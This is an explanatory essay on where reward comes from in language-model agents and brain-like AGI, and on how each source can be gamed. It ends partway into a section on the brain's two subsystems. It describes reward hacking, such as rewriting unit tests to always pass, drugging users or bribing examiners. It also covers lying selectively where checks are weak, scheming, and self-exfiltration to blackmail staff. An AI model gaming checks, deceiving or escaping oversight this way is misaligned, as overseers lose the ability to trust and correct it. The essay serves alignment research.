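# Where reward comes from in language-model agents and in brain-like AGI: which sources are easier to get right and which are easier to game

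## The sources of reward and the two questions asked of them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule (the reward function) turns what happened into a number (the reward), and a learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In the 2010s, this method produced programs that played Atari games and Go at superhuman level. AI companies now use it to turn language models, which start out as predictors of text, into agents that write software and carry out long tasks. Some researchers expect a different kind of AI that learns much as a brain does, which would also need a reward function.

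Designers of both language-model agents and brain-like AGI have to decide where the reward comes from. It can come from a program that checks answers, a model trained on people's judgements, a measured result in the world, or drives that are in place before learning starts. These sources differ in how easily designers can specify them correctly and how easily an agent can exploit them.

### Reward and value

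The reward function is usually a tiny part of the code, but much depends on it. Steven Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero gets better and better at winning if it receives +1 for a win and –1 for a loss, but the same training with the signs swapped makes it better and better at losing. An agent learns nothing from a reward that never varies. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes points out that MuZero, a later program in the same family, would emit random outputs forever if its reward were always 0.

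Reward comes after the act, often long after, so an agent choosing between plans needs a forecast. The value function is the agent's own learned estimate of future reward. A standard way to train it is temporal-difference learning. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm changes the estimate V(s) by this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

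Here α sets the speed of learning, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later reward. The term in brackets is the forecasting error. If V(s) is 0.2, the next situation has value 0.6, no reward arrives, α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the estimate rises to 0.24. Over many games, the effect of the final +1 spreads back to the early moves that made the win likely.

The reward function scores events after they happen, while the value function evaluates what the agent is considering. Some methods for training language models compare a group of attempts with one another instead of using a separate value function, so the learned preferences are stored in the model itself.

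### Two kinds of agent

A hybrid language-model agent starts from a pretrained language model and gains further ability through reinforcement learning, continual learning or planning. Pretraining involves no reward, since the model simply learns to predict human text. Much of the reinforcement learning that follows is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes the laboratories' current bet that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* gives a similar account, and adds that heavy investment in extending the gains to less checkable work has not yet produced large results.

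Continual learning is the least settled part. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it, for language-model agents, as using experience and feedback to update the model's weights, the state that surrounding software stores for the model, or both. Deployed products mostly leave the weights unchanged. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change its weights. One obstacle to changing them is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Agents therefore learn on the job mainly through notes and databases that software feeds back into the model's context.

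In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its results, and later corrections, in an external memory. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single trial 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved from a fixed store, and the method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Even so, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

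Methods that do change the weights are still research. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes an offline phase that moves what a model learned in use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers Google's October 2026 post on the method and treats whether it will reach products as an open question. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two routes and suggests that RLVR can refine how an agent uses the experience it has kept. Both routes need a signal that marks an experience as a success or a failure, and in deployment that signal arises outside the environments that the designers built and tested.

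Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that uses the same kind of algorithm as the brain. Byrnes thinks this algorithm is a yet-to-be-invented form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. One part proposes plans, a learned world-model supplies the concepts and predictions that go into them, and a critic, or value function, scores the plans. In humans, on his account, the reward function centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem and includes "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its reward function themselves and could use whatever code they liked. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain runs on reinforcement learning, as Byrnes acknowledges, and he attributes much of the dispute to how broadly people define the term.

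A language model depends less on its reward function than a brain-like AGI would. In Byrnes's view, a language model's abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which gives it a good deal of common sense about instructions before it receives any reward. A brain-like AGI would get its motivations from the reward function and whatever learning builds on it. The difference is one of degree, and in *Reward Function Design* he extends his worries to future language models if their competence comes to depend mostly on reinforcement learning.

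### One request, four sources

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton imagine a user who asks an AI agent to "help me learn Spanish". If the agent tutors this user for a year, the reward it gets for its teaching depends on the source of that reward.

A verifier is a program or procedure that checks an answer and returns a reward. Typical verifiers compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, check a formal proof, or run code against unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code does what it should. AlphaProof, a system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and, by Silver and Sutton's account, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. In the Spanish case, a verifier could compare the tutor's corrections with an answer key, which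 would accept only *hablé* as the first-person preterite of *hablar*. It could not check a conversation about the learner's weekend this way, because there is no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that the usefulness of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on the existence of a verifiable ground truth.

Where no key exists, designers can use a learned reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs. In the early form, which *RubricHub* (2026) describes, people compare responses and the model learns from their choices. A common formula puts the probability that people prefer response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and training fits the scores r to the recorded choices. The term also covers language models that grade against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria whose marks add up to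 one number. Such a grader could measure how good the Spanish lesson looks by reading a transcript and giving marks for explaining the subjunctive clearly, suiting the learner's level and being patient. Learned reward models can score a wider range of tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

Silver and Sutton object to rewards of this sort because the rater judges an action without seeing its consequences. They prefer an outcome reward, which comes from a measured result in the world, such as sales, heart rate, exam results or user ratings. For the Spanish request, they suggest the learner's exam results. These reflect what the learner can do, so a teaching method that no expert would have recommended can still earn reward. But the results may come only once a term, a holiday in Madrid can change them as much as the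 lessons do, and nobody can rerun the year. According to the essay on Patel's site, a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable: a thousand agents can attempt the same coding job in identical copies of one environment, but they cannot all try the same checkout on a live shopping site. A human learner is even harder to copy than a live site.

An innate drive is a part of the reward function that the genome or the programmer fixes before learning starts, such as pain, hunger or sympathy. The programmer of a Spanish tutor would write a far more general drive than teaching Spanish and rely on learning to connect it to the task. Byrnes's account of human social instincts includes a sympathy reward, which responds to a person's belief that a friend is happy or suffering, and an approval reward, which responds to the thought of being admired. A tutor with drives like these would receive reward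 when it believed the learner was pleased, for example at following a film, and a penalty when it believed the learner was miserable. The value function would come to assign high value to good lessons because they tend to precede moments when the learner seems pleased. This source of reward measures the agent's own reading of the learner's state and does not depend on the exam.

Byrnes calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. The answer key, the graded transcript and the exam mark are all behaviorist. A non-behaviorist reward depends partly on what the agent is thinking, read from its internal states. The sympathy reward and a curiosity drive are both non-behaviorist. He thinks the difference is decisive because a behaviorist penalty for lying can only apply to lies that someone detects.

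In practice, the four sources overlap. A user's star rating is an outcome reward if it is used directly in training, but it is training data for a learned reward model if a company trains a grader on it. Silver and Sutton's own scheme mixes sources, using a neural network that selects and combines measured signals to suit the user's goal and is then fine-tuned on the user's reported satisfaction.

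### How training goes wrong

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Byrnes gives the example of a reward function that awards points for code that passes its unit tests. An agent can collect the points by replacing the tests with a line that returns "True" whatever the code does. The reward function still works exactly as its programmers wrote it. This is a false positive, meaning that the reward source rewards a wrong or unwanted result.

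In goal misgeneralization, the learned value function diverges from the reward function in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would produce high reward, but they have never taken it, and their value function, which determines what they do, assigns the plan a low value. Some people who are already addicted take naltrexone or disulfiram, which in effect edits the reward function to agree with the value function. This is sensible for the person, but if an AI agent did the same, a programmer who had written its reward function and expected it to govern the agent would have lost control.

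Reducing one of these two failures can make the other worse. Byrnes explains why in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his introductory series that he revised in January 2026. If the value function predicted reward perfectly, it would assign a very high value to a plan to break into the reward signal and set it to the maximum. If it predicts reward imperfectly, that is misgeneralization by definition. Byrnes concludes that an update to the value function is good only when it brings the agent closer to the designer's intention, and that predicting reward more accurately may do the opposite. A good reward source therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what its designer intended.

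### Criteria for the comparison

A source is easier to get right if designers can write down what they want in it. They can usually write down a number to reward, but that number can still leave out much of what they want. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory whose bonus depended on how many shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. The bonus rule was clear, but it left out most of what anyone wants from a shoe factory. An exam mark is a better proxy for knowing Spanish than a shoe count is for useful footwear, but it is also incomplete. With an innate drive such as sympathy, the difficulty is writing the rule at all, because nobody yet knows how to express sympathy in code.

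It also helps if designers can find the errors before training. An engineer can test an answer key on thousands of right and wrong sentences in an afternoon, and can compare a grader's marks with those of human teachers. But an exam's faults as a target may show only after a tutor has taught to it. Developers now often find such faults through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop": train the agent, watch what it does, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hide its aims. If he is right, errors that only training can reveal will become much harder to correct.

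The remaining part of getting a source right is coverage, which often trades off against the other parts. The answer key does well on the first two parts but doesn't cover most of what a tutor does. A drive like sympathy would cover nearly everything a tutor does, but it is the hardest of the four sources to write.

How easily an agent can game a reward source depends less on how often the source makes errors than on whether the agent can cause them. A tutor can't exploit a clerk who mistypes one exam mark in fifty at random, but if the examiners reuse old papers, the tutor can drill students on those papers and produce false positives, marks that overstate what the students know.

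False positives may also become more common as the agent becomes more capable. With a fixed table of verb forms, a stronger agent has no new way to be rewarded for wrong answers. A grader that reads transcripts is easier to fool, because a stronger agent can write lessons that look better to the grader without teaching any more Spanish.

Finally, an agent may be able to alter the source itself. The tutor might change the file that holds the answer key, get into the examination board's records, or wear the learner down until they give five stars. Byrnes gives the example of a reward button that a person presses when the agent behaves well. An agent with enough power over that person can have the button pressed however it behaves. Innate drives are also code on a computer, which the agent might learn to break into. Byrnes does not think it is realistic to make such tampering impossible for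 a highly intelligent and motivated agent. Sources can still be compared by how capable an agent must be before it can tamper with them, and by whether its training has given it a reason to try.

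## Arguments about rewards that see only behaviour and results

Verifiers, learned reward models and outcome rewards are all behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, because they don't depend on what the agent was thinking. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that such rewards will eventually produce agents that cooperate only while misbehaviour looks risky. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton are more hopeful, and in 2025 they proposed steering powerful agents with measured results.

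### A reward function that adapts to its user

Silver and Sutton prefer measured consequences to expert ratings as a source of reward, but they allow people to supply the reward if those people report what happened to them. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can tell the agent whether it tasted good.

The designer still has to choose which consequences to reward. Silver and Sutton think that maximising even one signal in a complex environment might produce broad intelligence, since a simple goal there can require many skills. But an agent trained to maximise one fixed signal would not do what different users ask of it. They therefore suggest using a neural network as the reward function, which would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and return a single number. For the request "improve my fitness", the number might depend on heart rate, sleep duration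 and steps taken.

Learning then happens on two levels. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the measured signals, w the adjustable settings of the reward network, and π a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. In simplified notation:

Lower level: find the policy π_w that maximises the expected total of R_w(x₁, …, xₙ)

Upper level: adjust w to increase the user's reported satisfaction with π_w

If the fitness agent raises the step count by nagging its user to walk at midnight and the user complains, the upper level puts less weight on steps and more on sleep. A wearable device can supply thousands of readings for each complaint, so Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a lot of autonomous learning.

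They count this adaptability as a safety benefit. If an AI set out to turn the Earth's resources into paperclips, as in the well-known thought experiment, signs of human concern would change the reward function in their scheme before it did so. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system, and grant that neither process guarantees perfect alignment. They also concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

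### Byrnes's objection to the search

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mostly from experience, but he objects to the set of reward functions that the upper level has to choose from. He imagines a hundred measured inputs, each with a coefficient, and "good" and "bad" buttons that guide the choice of coefficients. He calls this space of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help.

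He gives examples. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user into endless exercise. If it counts sleep, the agent can drug the user. An agent that has five years to teach someone Spanish could amass money and bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent one more thing to control, and it might coerce the user into giving good reports.

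These examples can't prove that every setting is bad, but they have a common cause. Each signal is a measurement, and a powerful enough agent can change the measurement without improving what it stands for. No choice of w can separate two situations that produce identical readings. Adding signals would help somewhat, since a paint shaker doesn't raise anyone's heart rate, but it would only increase the skill the agent needs to fake them all.

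The upper level makes its corrections after the user has noticed a problem. That is soon enough for a problem like midnight walks, but Byrnes worries about an agent that foresees the correction and prevents it. He quotes Silver, who said on a DeepMind podcast that a system attentive to human distress would change course once its paperclips began to upset people. Silver added that an enormous amount of research remained to be done. Byrnes answers that such a system could also score well by altering people so that they show less distress.

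One reader objected that a young agent would be penalised whenever it coerced anyone, and so would learn not to try. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns in chess that losing its queen is bad, but can still recognise a winning queen sacrifice. The analogy is imperfect because AlphaZero can practise sacrifices over millions of games, while an agent planning to overpower its supervisors has no such practice. Byrnes expects future algorithms to carry out unprecedented plans on the first try, as people did with the moon landing. His forecast depends on that expectation at least as much as on the flaws of any one reward.

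In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton questions the worry itself. He points out that these AIs don't exist yet and suggests that people may be casting them as a threatening "other". Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton's own chapter reasons in detail about AIs that don't exist yet. He is right about that, and Sutton's remark does not address what the upper level would do once an agent controlled its own feedback.

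Byrnes thinks that rewards from people could work commercially for some time. He suggests telling the person with the reward button to press it only when they are sure they won't regret it, for example after the money has reached the bank and a waiting period has passed. This would get an agent to earn money until it could seize the button, but it would not get an agent to do sound research on AI alignment, where people can be persuaded by bad arguments and may never find out. On this account, an outcome reward is fairly easy to specify wherever the user can eventually tell success from failure.

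### The unhackability theorem

Byrnes's examples suggest that proxies for what people want will usually fail somewhere. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical version of that suspicion. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions, one of which is the proxy and the other the true goal. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

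J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from one policy to another can increase reward under one function and decrease it under the other. Two reward functions are unhackable if no pair of policies differs in this way.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which matter equally to its owner, so the true rewards are [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 0, 0], which rewards only cleaning the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would prefer the reverse. A proxy of [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but no plan that scores higher than another on the proxy leaves fewer rooms clean.

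That result holds only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. If it can, a plan to clean only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns an average of 0.5 in both proxy reward and true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 in proxy reward and 1 in true reward. The proxy gives the worse plan a higher reward, so the pair is hackable.

The theorem in Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. A proxy that isn't constant and ranks some policies differently from the true goal is therefore hackable.

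The proof rests on the fact that expected reward is linear. A policy's total is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a)

where F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times, with later times discounted, that the policy takes action a in situation s. Each policy is then a point in a space of such counts, and each reward function defines one direction in that space as uphill. If two functions have different uphill directions, some small step goes up for one and down for the other. The stochastic policies fill a region with volume, so from a point inside it that step always leads to another available policy.

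The theorem still applies if a designer cares only about policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only about policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets have volume. But for any true reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set. However, this result only establishes that the proxy exists, and the construction starts from the true reward function, which the designer doesn't have. For infinite sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't, and leave the general case open.

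*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies: the best policy under the repaired proxy and a reference policy. Even this small set is useful, because it means the best policy can't score higher than the reference policy on the repaired proxy while doing worse on the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

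The theorem concerns what could happen, and hackable proxies often do no harm. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy and a true reward as hackable even if they conflict only over a policy that does great good but scores badly on the proxy, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

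The theorem supports Byrnes's doubts about rewarding a narrow task and hoping that broader values survive, since Skalse and colleagues conclude that a narrow reward and a broad one will always be hackable with respect to each other. But it applies to any pair of reward functions, wherever they come from, so it is not an argument against behaviorist rewards in particular. An innate drive such as sympathy is also a proxy for what its designer wants.

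### Punished for lying, or punished for being caught

Byrnes argues that training consistently favours "don't get caught lying" but favours "don't lie" only some of the time, because a penalty for lying applies only to lies that someone detects.

Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of reward from a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. If p is the chance of being caught, a lie changes the agent's reward by 1 − 10p on average, which is positive when p is below 0.1. Suppose also that the checks are weak in a fifth of cases, where p is 0.02, and strong in the rest, where p is 0.5. On average, a lie then gains the agent 0.8 in a weakly checked case and loses it 4 in any other.

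| Policy | Average reward per case |
|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 |
| Always lie | −3.04 |
| Lie only where the checks are weak | 0.16 |

These checks would catch about 40% of the lies of an agent that lied every time. That is four times the break-even rate, but lying selectively still earns the most reward. The average detection rate matters less than the lowest rate among the kinds of cases the agent can tell apart. An agent that can't tell them apart faces the average rate, so it earns the most by being honest. The penalty stops working when the agent becomes good at predicting when it will be caught, a skill that improves with general ability.

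The designer could raise the penalty. At a detection rate of 0.02, lying loses reward on average if the penalty is above 50. But the checks also penalize some honest answers by mistake. If they flag 1% of honest answers, the penalty must exceed 1/(0.02 − 0.01) = 100 for honesty to earn more than lying. If they flag honest answers at the same rate as lies, no penalty is large enough.

With these payoffs, designers need to catch more than one lie in ten in every kind of case that the agent can recognise. That is hard when the agent keeps finding new kinds of case, but it doesn't require catching every lie. This weakens Byrnes's argument that the agent will learn not to get caught because designers can't catch misbehaviour with 100% reliability.

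Byrnes then turns from selective lying to scheming, by which he means pretending to cooperate while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do enormous harm. He argues that an AI able to copy itself out of the laboratory would gain a "friend on the outside" that could help with almost any goal. The copy could buy computing power to win video games, hire ghostwriters for a scientific paper, or blackmail staff into setting the reward to its maximum.

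He admits that this argument is not conclusive, because training often misses the most rewarding strategy. There is also a gap between its two steps, because an agent can tell thousands of small lies in training and be rewarded for each, whereas it would escape only once, without having been rewarded for escaping before. Scheming would have to arise from how the agent generalises, which is what most of the objections to Byrnes are about.

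### Traps, simple rules and better graders

One remedy is to use honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that the designers watch closely. In the example above, suppose that one in twelve of the cases that look weakly checked is a honeypot, where detection is certain. If the agent can't tell which ones are honeypots, its chance of being caught lying in such a case rises to just above 0.1, and lying no longer increases its expected reward.

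Byrnes doubts that traps change what an agent wants, though he does not dispute that they can deter it. He gives the example of a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will not wait in his cell for the police. He has learned which attempts fail, but he still wants to be free. Similarly, Byrnes thinks, an AI caught in a honeypot will conclude that this was not a good opportunity, and it will get better at recognising good ones.

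Byrnes's analogy is weaker than he suggests. The prisoner wanted freedom before he ever saw the prison, but an AI's liking for undetected rule-breaking would have to come from its training, and honeypots that were present from the start might stop that liking from forming. His argument is stronger for an agent that has already benefited from undetected violations, and he thinks some such benefit is unavoidable because an agent learns rules partly by breaking them. He recommends honeypots as a sanity check, not as the main plan. That seems right for agents that can tell a honeypot from a real opportunity, but he probably underestimates how useful honeypots are for weaker agents.

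Another objection is that learning algorithms may prefer simple policies, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that present-day algorithms already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions earn reward. For example, an agent playing Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. In his view, a preference for simplicity can decide between policies that earn equal reward, but not when the agent has found that sneaky behaviour earns more.

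Whether he is right depends on how often lying earns extra reward. In the example, selective lying earns an extra 0.16 per case, which would soon outweigh a mild preference for simplicity. If the weakly checked cases were one in a thousand instead of one in five, the extra reward would fall to 0.0008 per case. Training might well keep a simple honest policy then, particularly if the rare cases had little in common. The objection therefore has some force when nearly all cases are checked well, but very little when agents regularly meet weak checks.

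In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano placed his hopes in training with a reward function that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". Byrnes is unsure what Christiano has in mind, but takes it to mean AI assistants that help people catch sneaky behaviour. Byrnes had described how an agent could move gradually from flattery to manipulation, and from failing to mention a problem to hiding it. He concedes that capable assistants could stop an agent from going far in that direction, which would weaken part of his case. But he maintains that imperfect assistants would still train the agent to avoid being caught, and adds that the assistants might be scheming too.

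This is the strongest objection to his argument. If the break-even detection rate is 10%, a grader that keeps pace with the agent can be imperfect and still make lying earn less reward on average than honesty in every kind of case the agent knows about. But the grader has to keep up continuously and be trustworthy itself, so the plan assumes a partial solution to the problem it is meant to solve. The plan also helps less with verifiers than with learned graders, because a fixed test suite doesn't improve as the agent does.

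Companies also have commercial reasons to stop their models from cheating. Byrnes accepts this for obvious cheating, such as the frequent lies of OpenAI's o3 model, which he says ordinary methods can train away. One of his readers argues that companies will have to solve reward hacking to make any progress, because an agent that fakes its research results is not a useful researcher. Byrnes replies that users can wait to reward a result until they know it holds up. Waiting works only if someone eventually discovers the fault, and he is concerned about faults that an agent hides until it is too late to correct them.

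### Short-horizon approval

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, aims to remove the incentive for long-range schemes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens an action at time t in proportion to its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The later reward terms give the agent credit for actions that set up future rewards. For example, an agent might write the tests for a program and then write the program. Easy tests earn it no immediate reward, but they make the later reward more likely, so ordinary training reinforces writing them. MONA drops the later terms and adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward. The overseer considers the long-term merits of the tests, and the agent gains nothing from making them easy to pass later.

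*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the kind of agent this might produce, one that would care about the return on its current action and not about the total for the whole task. Taking over the world in a single action is close to impossible, and conspiring across actions would be harder if each were chosen only for its own return. Redwood Research finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the arguments that such conspiracies would be hard are fragile.

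Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would hold agents back. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, he observes that they and the MONA team, all of whom worked at DeepMind, use similar language to describe agents that carry out effective long-term plans people don't understand. Silver and Sutton see this as the route to new discoveries, while the MONA team sees it as the danger. An overseer who approves each step in advance also does the prejudging that Silver and Sutton want to abandon.

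This objection is about MONA's usefulness and leaves the safety argument for it largely intact. Byrnes credits MONA-like features of current training with limiting the harm that language models do. MONA makes elaborate plots less rewarding, but it can't prevent deception within a single step, because an agent that gains from an overseer's approval also gains from misleading the overseer about that step. The calculation about lying therefore applies unchanged. Developers will also be tempted to relax MONA when they want agents that can handle longer projects.

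### Whether agents come to want reward

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, claims that trained agents do not come to want reward. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. An agent rewarded for good scientific papers might end up caring about papers or about solving puzzles, or might just acquire working habits, without ever thinking about reward. If Turner is right, we may learn little about a trained agent by arguing from what would maximise its reward.

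Byrnes already accepts part of this. His example of people who refuse an addictive drug depends on the difference between what would be rewarding and what a person values. He also says his argument does not need an agent that wants reward, because an AI that truly wanted to write a good paper could still use a friend on the outside with its own experiments and hired help. He expects the AI to want to impress whoever is grading the paper, which would be worse.

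Redwood Research describes three families of motive that would score about equally well in training. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something close to it such as being chosen for deployment. Schemers pursue some other goal and score well as a means to it. The third family consists of mixtures of narrower motives that happen to add up to high-scoring behaviour. Because the reward barely distinguishes between the three, it can't determine which one emerges. That depends on which one the learning process produces most easily.

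Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that schemers would win out in training. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "score well only while this serves my real goal", which may fade if the model never uses it during training. This is a good reply to Byrnes for language models, but a weaker one for brain-like AGI, because an agent that plans towards distant goals all day constantly uses the abilities that scheming requires.

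The families also differ in how easily developers could detect them. In one suggested experiment, called an honest test, developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training inside an isolated container. If it believed the offer, an AI that cared only about its current reward would set that reward to the maximum, revealing its motive. A schemer would decline. But training against the results of such tests may only teach the AI to distrust the offer, or may select for motives that are harder to detect. Turner's point makes it harder to defend confident predictions of scheming, and also harder to be confident that a well-chosen reward will produce the motive its designer intended.

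### Hybrid agents and the share of pretraining

Byrnes directs most of this argument at brain-like AGI, because he credits pretraining with the decent behaviour of today's language models as well as their abilities. A model that learns to predict the next word in human writing produces that word when it runs, so it directly imitates the conduct it has observed, without any reward. People, by contrast, imitate because they want to. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding may want to try it, but may want to stay away if the skateboarder is an acquaintance they despise.

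Byrnes uses this to explain why training on human preferences has not already produced schemers. Developers who train a model against a learned reward model usually limit how far its weights can move. Without that limit, he says, the model produces harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. He is more worried about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He suspects the damage has been limited because the training has MONA-like features and because the good conduct from pretraining has not yet worn off. But developers may give up the MONA-like features to get more capable agents, and more RLVR would dilute the good conduct.

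Researchers dispute how much ability pretraining supplies. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes acknowledges that his claim isn't obvious and cites three 2025 papers that play down the role of RLVR, by Yue and colleagues, by Karan and Du, and by Venhoff and colleagues. Sceptics of this kind generally argue that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the pretrained model could already do. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts give it about a 95% chance of solving it at least once. Training that raises the rate to 90% makes the model far more reliable, but the model could already find the solution before that training.

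Readers have objected that this evidence goes out of date quickly. One argues that the selection account may fit a model such as OpenAI's o1, but probably not its successor o3, whose developers used more reinforcement learning. Another points out that reinforcement learning's share of training keeps growing, which should make Byrnes less sure of conclusions drawn from earlier models. Both readers give reasons for doubt, but neither measures pretraining's share.

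Selecting an ability also becomes harder to distinguish from creating one as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time, its chance of completing the whole task is about 1 in 10³⁰, so no realistic number of attempts would succeed. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the task more than a third of the time. Training has then made the whole task feasible by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. For agents that carry out long projects, Byrnes's claim could therefore hold for each step and still give a misleading picture of what reinforcement learning adds.

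The share of a model's ability that comes from reinforcement learning may be the wrong measure of its safety. Reinforcement learning can teach a model bad conduct without adding any new ability, because it has already learned from pretraining how people cheat, and a flawed verifier only has to make cheating more frequent. Byrnes's observation that RLVR-trained models lie and cheat fits this explanation better than a gradual dilution of pretraining's influence that becomes dangerous only late in the process. His argument about lying therefore applies to hybrid agents wherever a verifier can be fooled, even if his forecast of full-blown scheming doesn't.

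Byrnes argues that, in the longer term, either language models will stay limited and another kind of AI will overtake them, or they will change into the kind of agent his argument is about. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and opening it to find new sciences, much as humanity developed everything from language to industry without outside instruction. AIs that only imitate people could not do this, he thinks, because the new sciences would not be in their training data. To succeed, the AIs would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and it would have to be based on results. As they learned more from those results, the influence of pretraining would shrink towards nothing.

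One participant in the discussion of that essay thinks the second outcome could still go well. Developers already use character training, which teaches a model to follow a written description of good character. They could continue it throughout continual learning, so that it always makes up a fair share of the updates. The model could also check new lessons against the character it already has, much as people interpret their experiences in light of their values. The participant thinks such measures are more than 50% likely to produce well-behaved AIs, but is somewhat less confident about superintelligence.

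Byrnes calls the idea interesting but gives a reason to think it would fail. He argues that character training works because, in human writing, the words "I will be honest" usually come before honest statements. If people had always followed those words with a lie, the same training would produce liars. The further a model drifts from its pretrained state, the less reason there is to expect the association to hold. Developers could use a frozen copy of the early model as the judge. But under strong optimisation the agent would learn to fool a judge that never improves, and weak optimisation might fail to pull back a model that had drifted far.

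His reply is most convincing for the sealed box, where the agent learns for centuries without human contact. Near-future agents will work among people and keep reading what people write, and developers can mix human text into each round of training, all of which slows the drift. Reserving a fixed share of updates for character training would stop it from vanishing, but would not guarantee it a fixed share of influence over what the agent does. If lying earns reward in some recognisable kind of case that character training never covers, the two forms of training need not conflict, and the agent could learn to lie there while keeping its good character everywhere else.

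## How designed innate drives would work

An agent that is penalized for lying only when it is caught can learn to lie only when nobody will notice. Byrnes is looking for a reward function that would also respond when the agent thinks about deceiving someone. He takes the human brain as his model because most people don't learn to cheat their friends whenever they're out of sight. If he is right about why people don't learn this, the brain already has a reward function of this kind, and engineers could study it.

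### Two subsystems

Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether their parts must learn before they are useful. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In his view, these parts produce useless output early in life and improve through learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth because the genome specifies what its circuits do.

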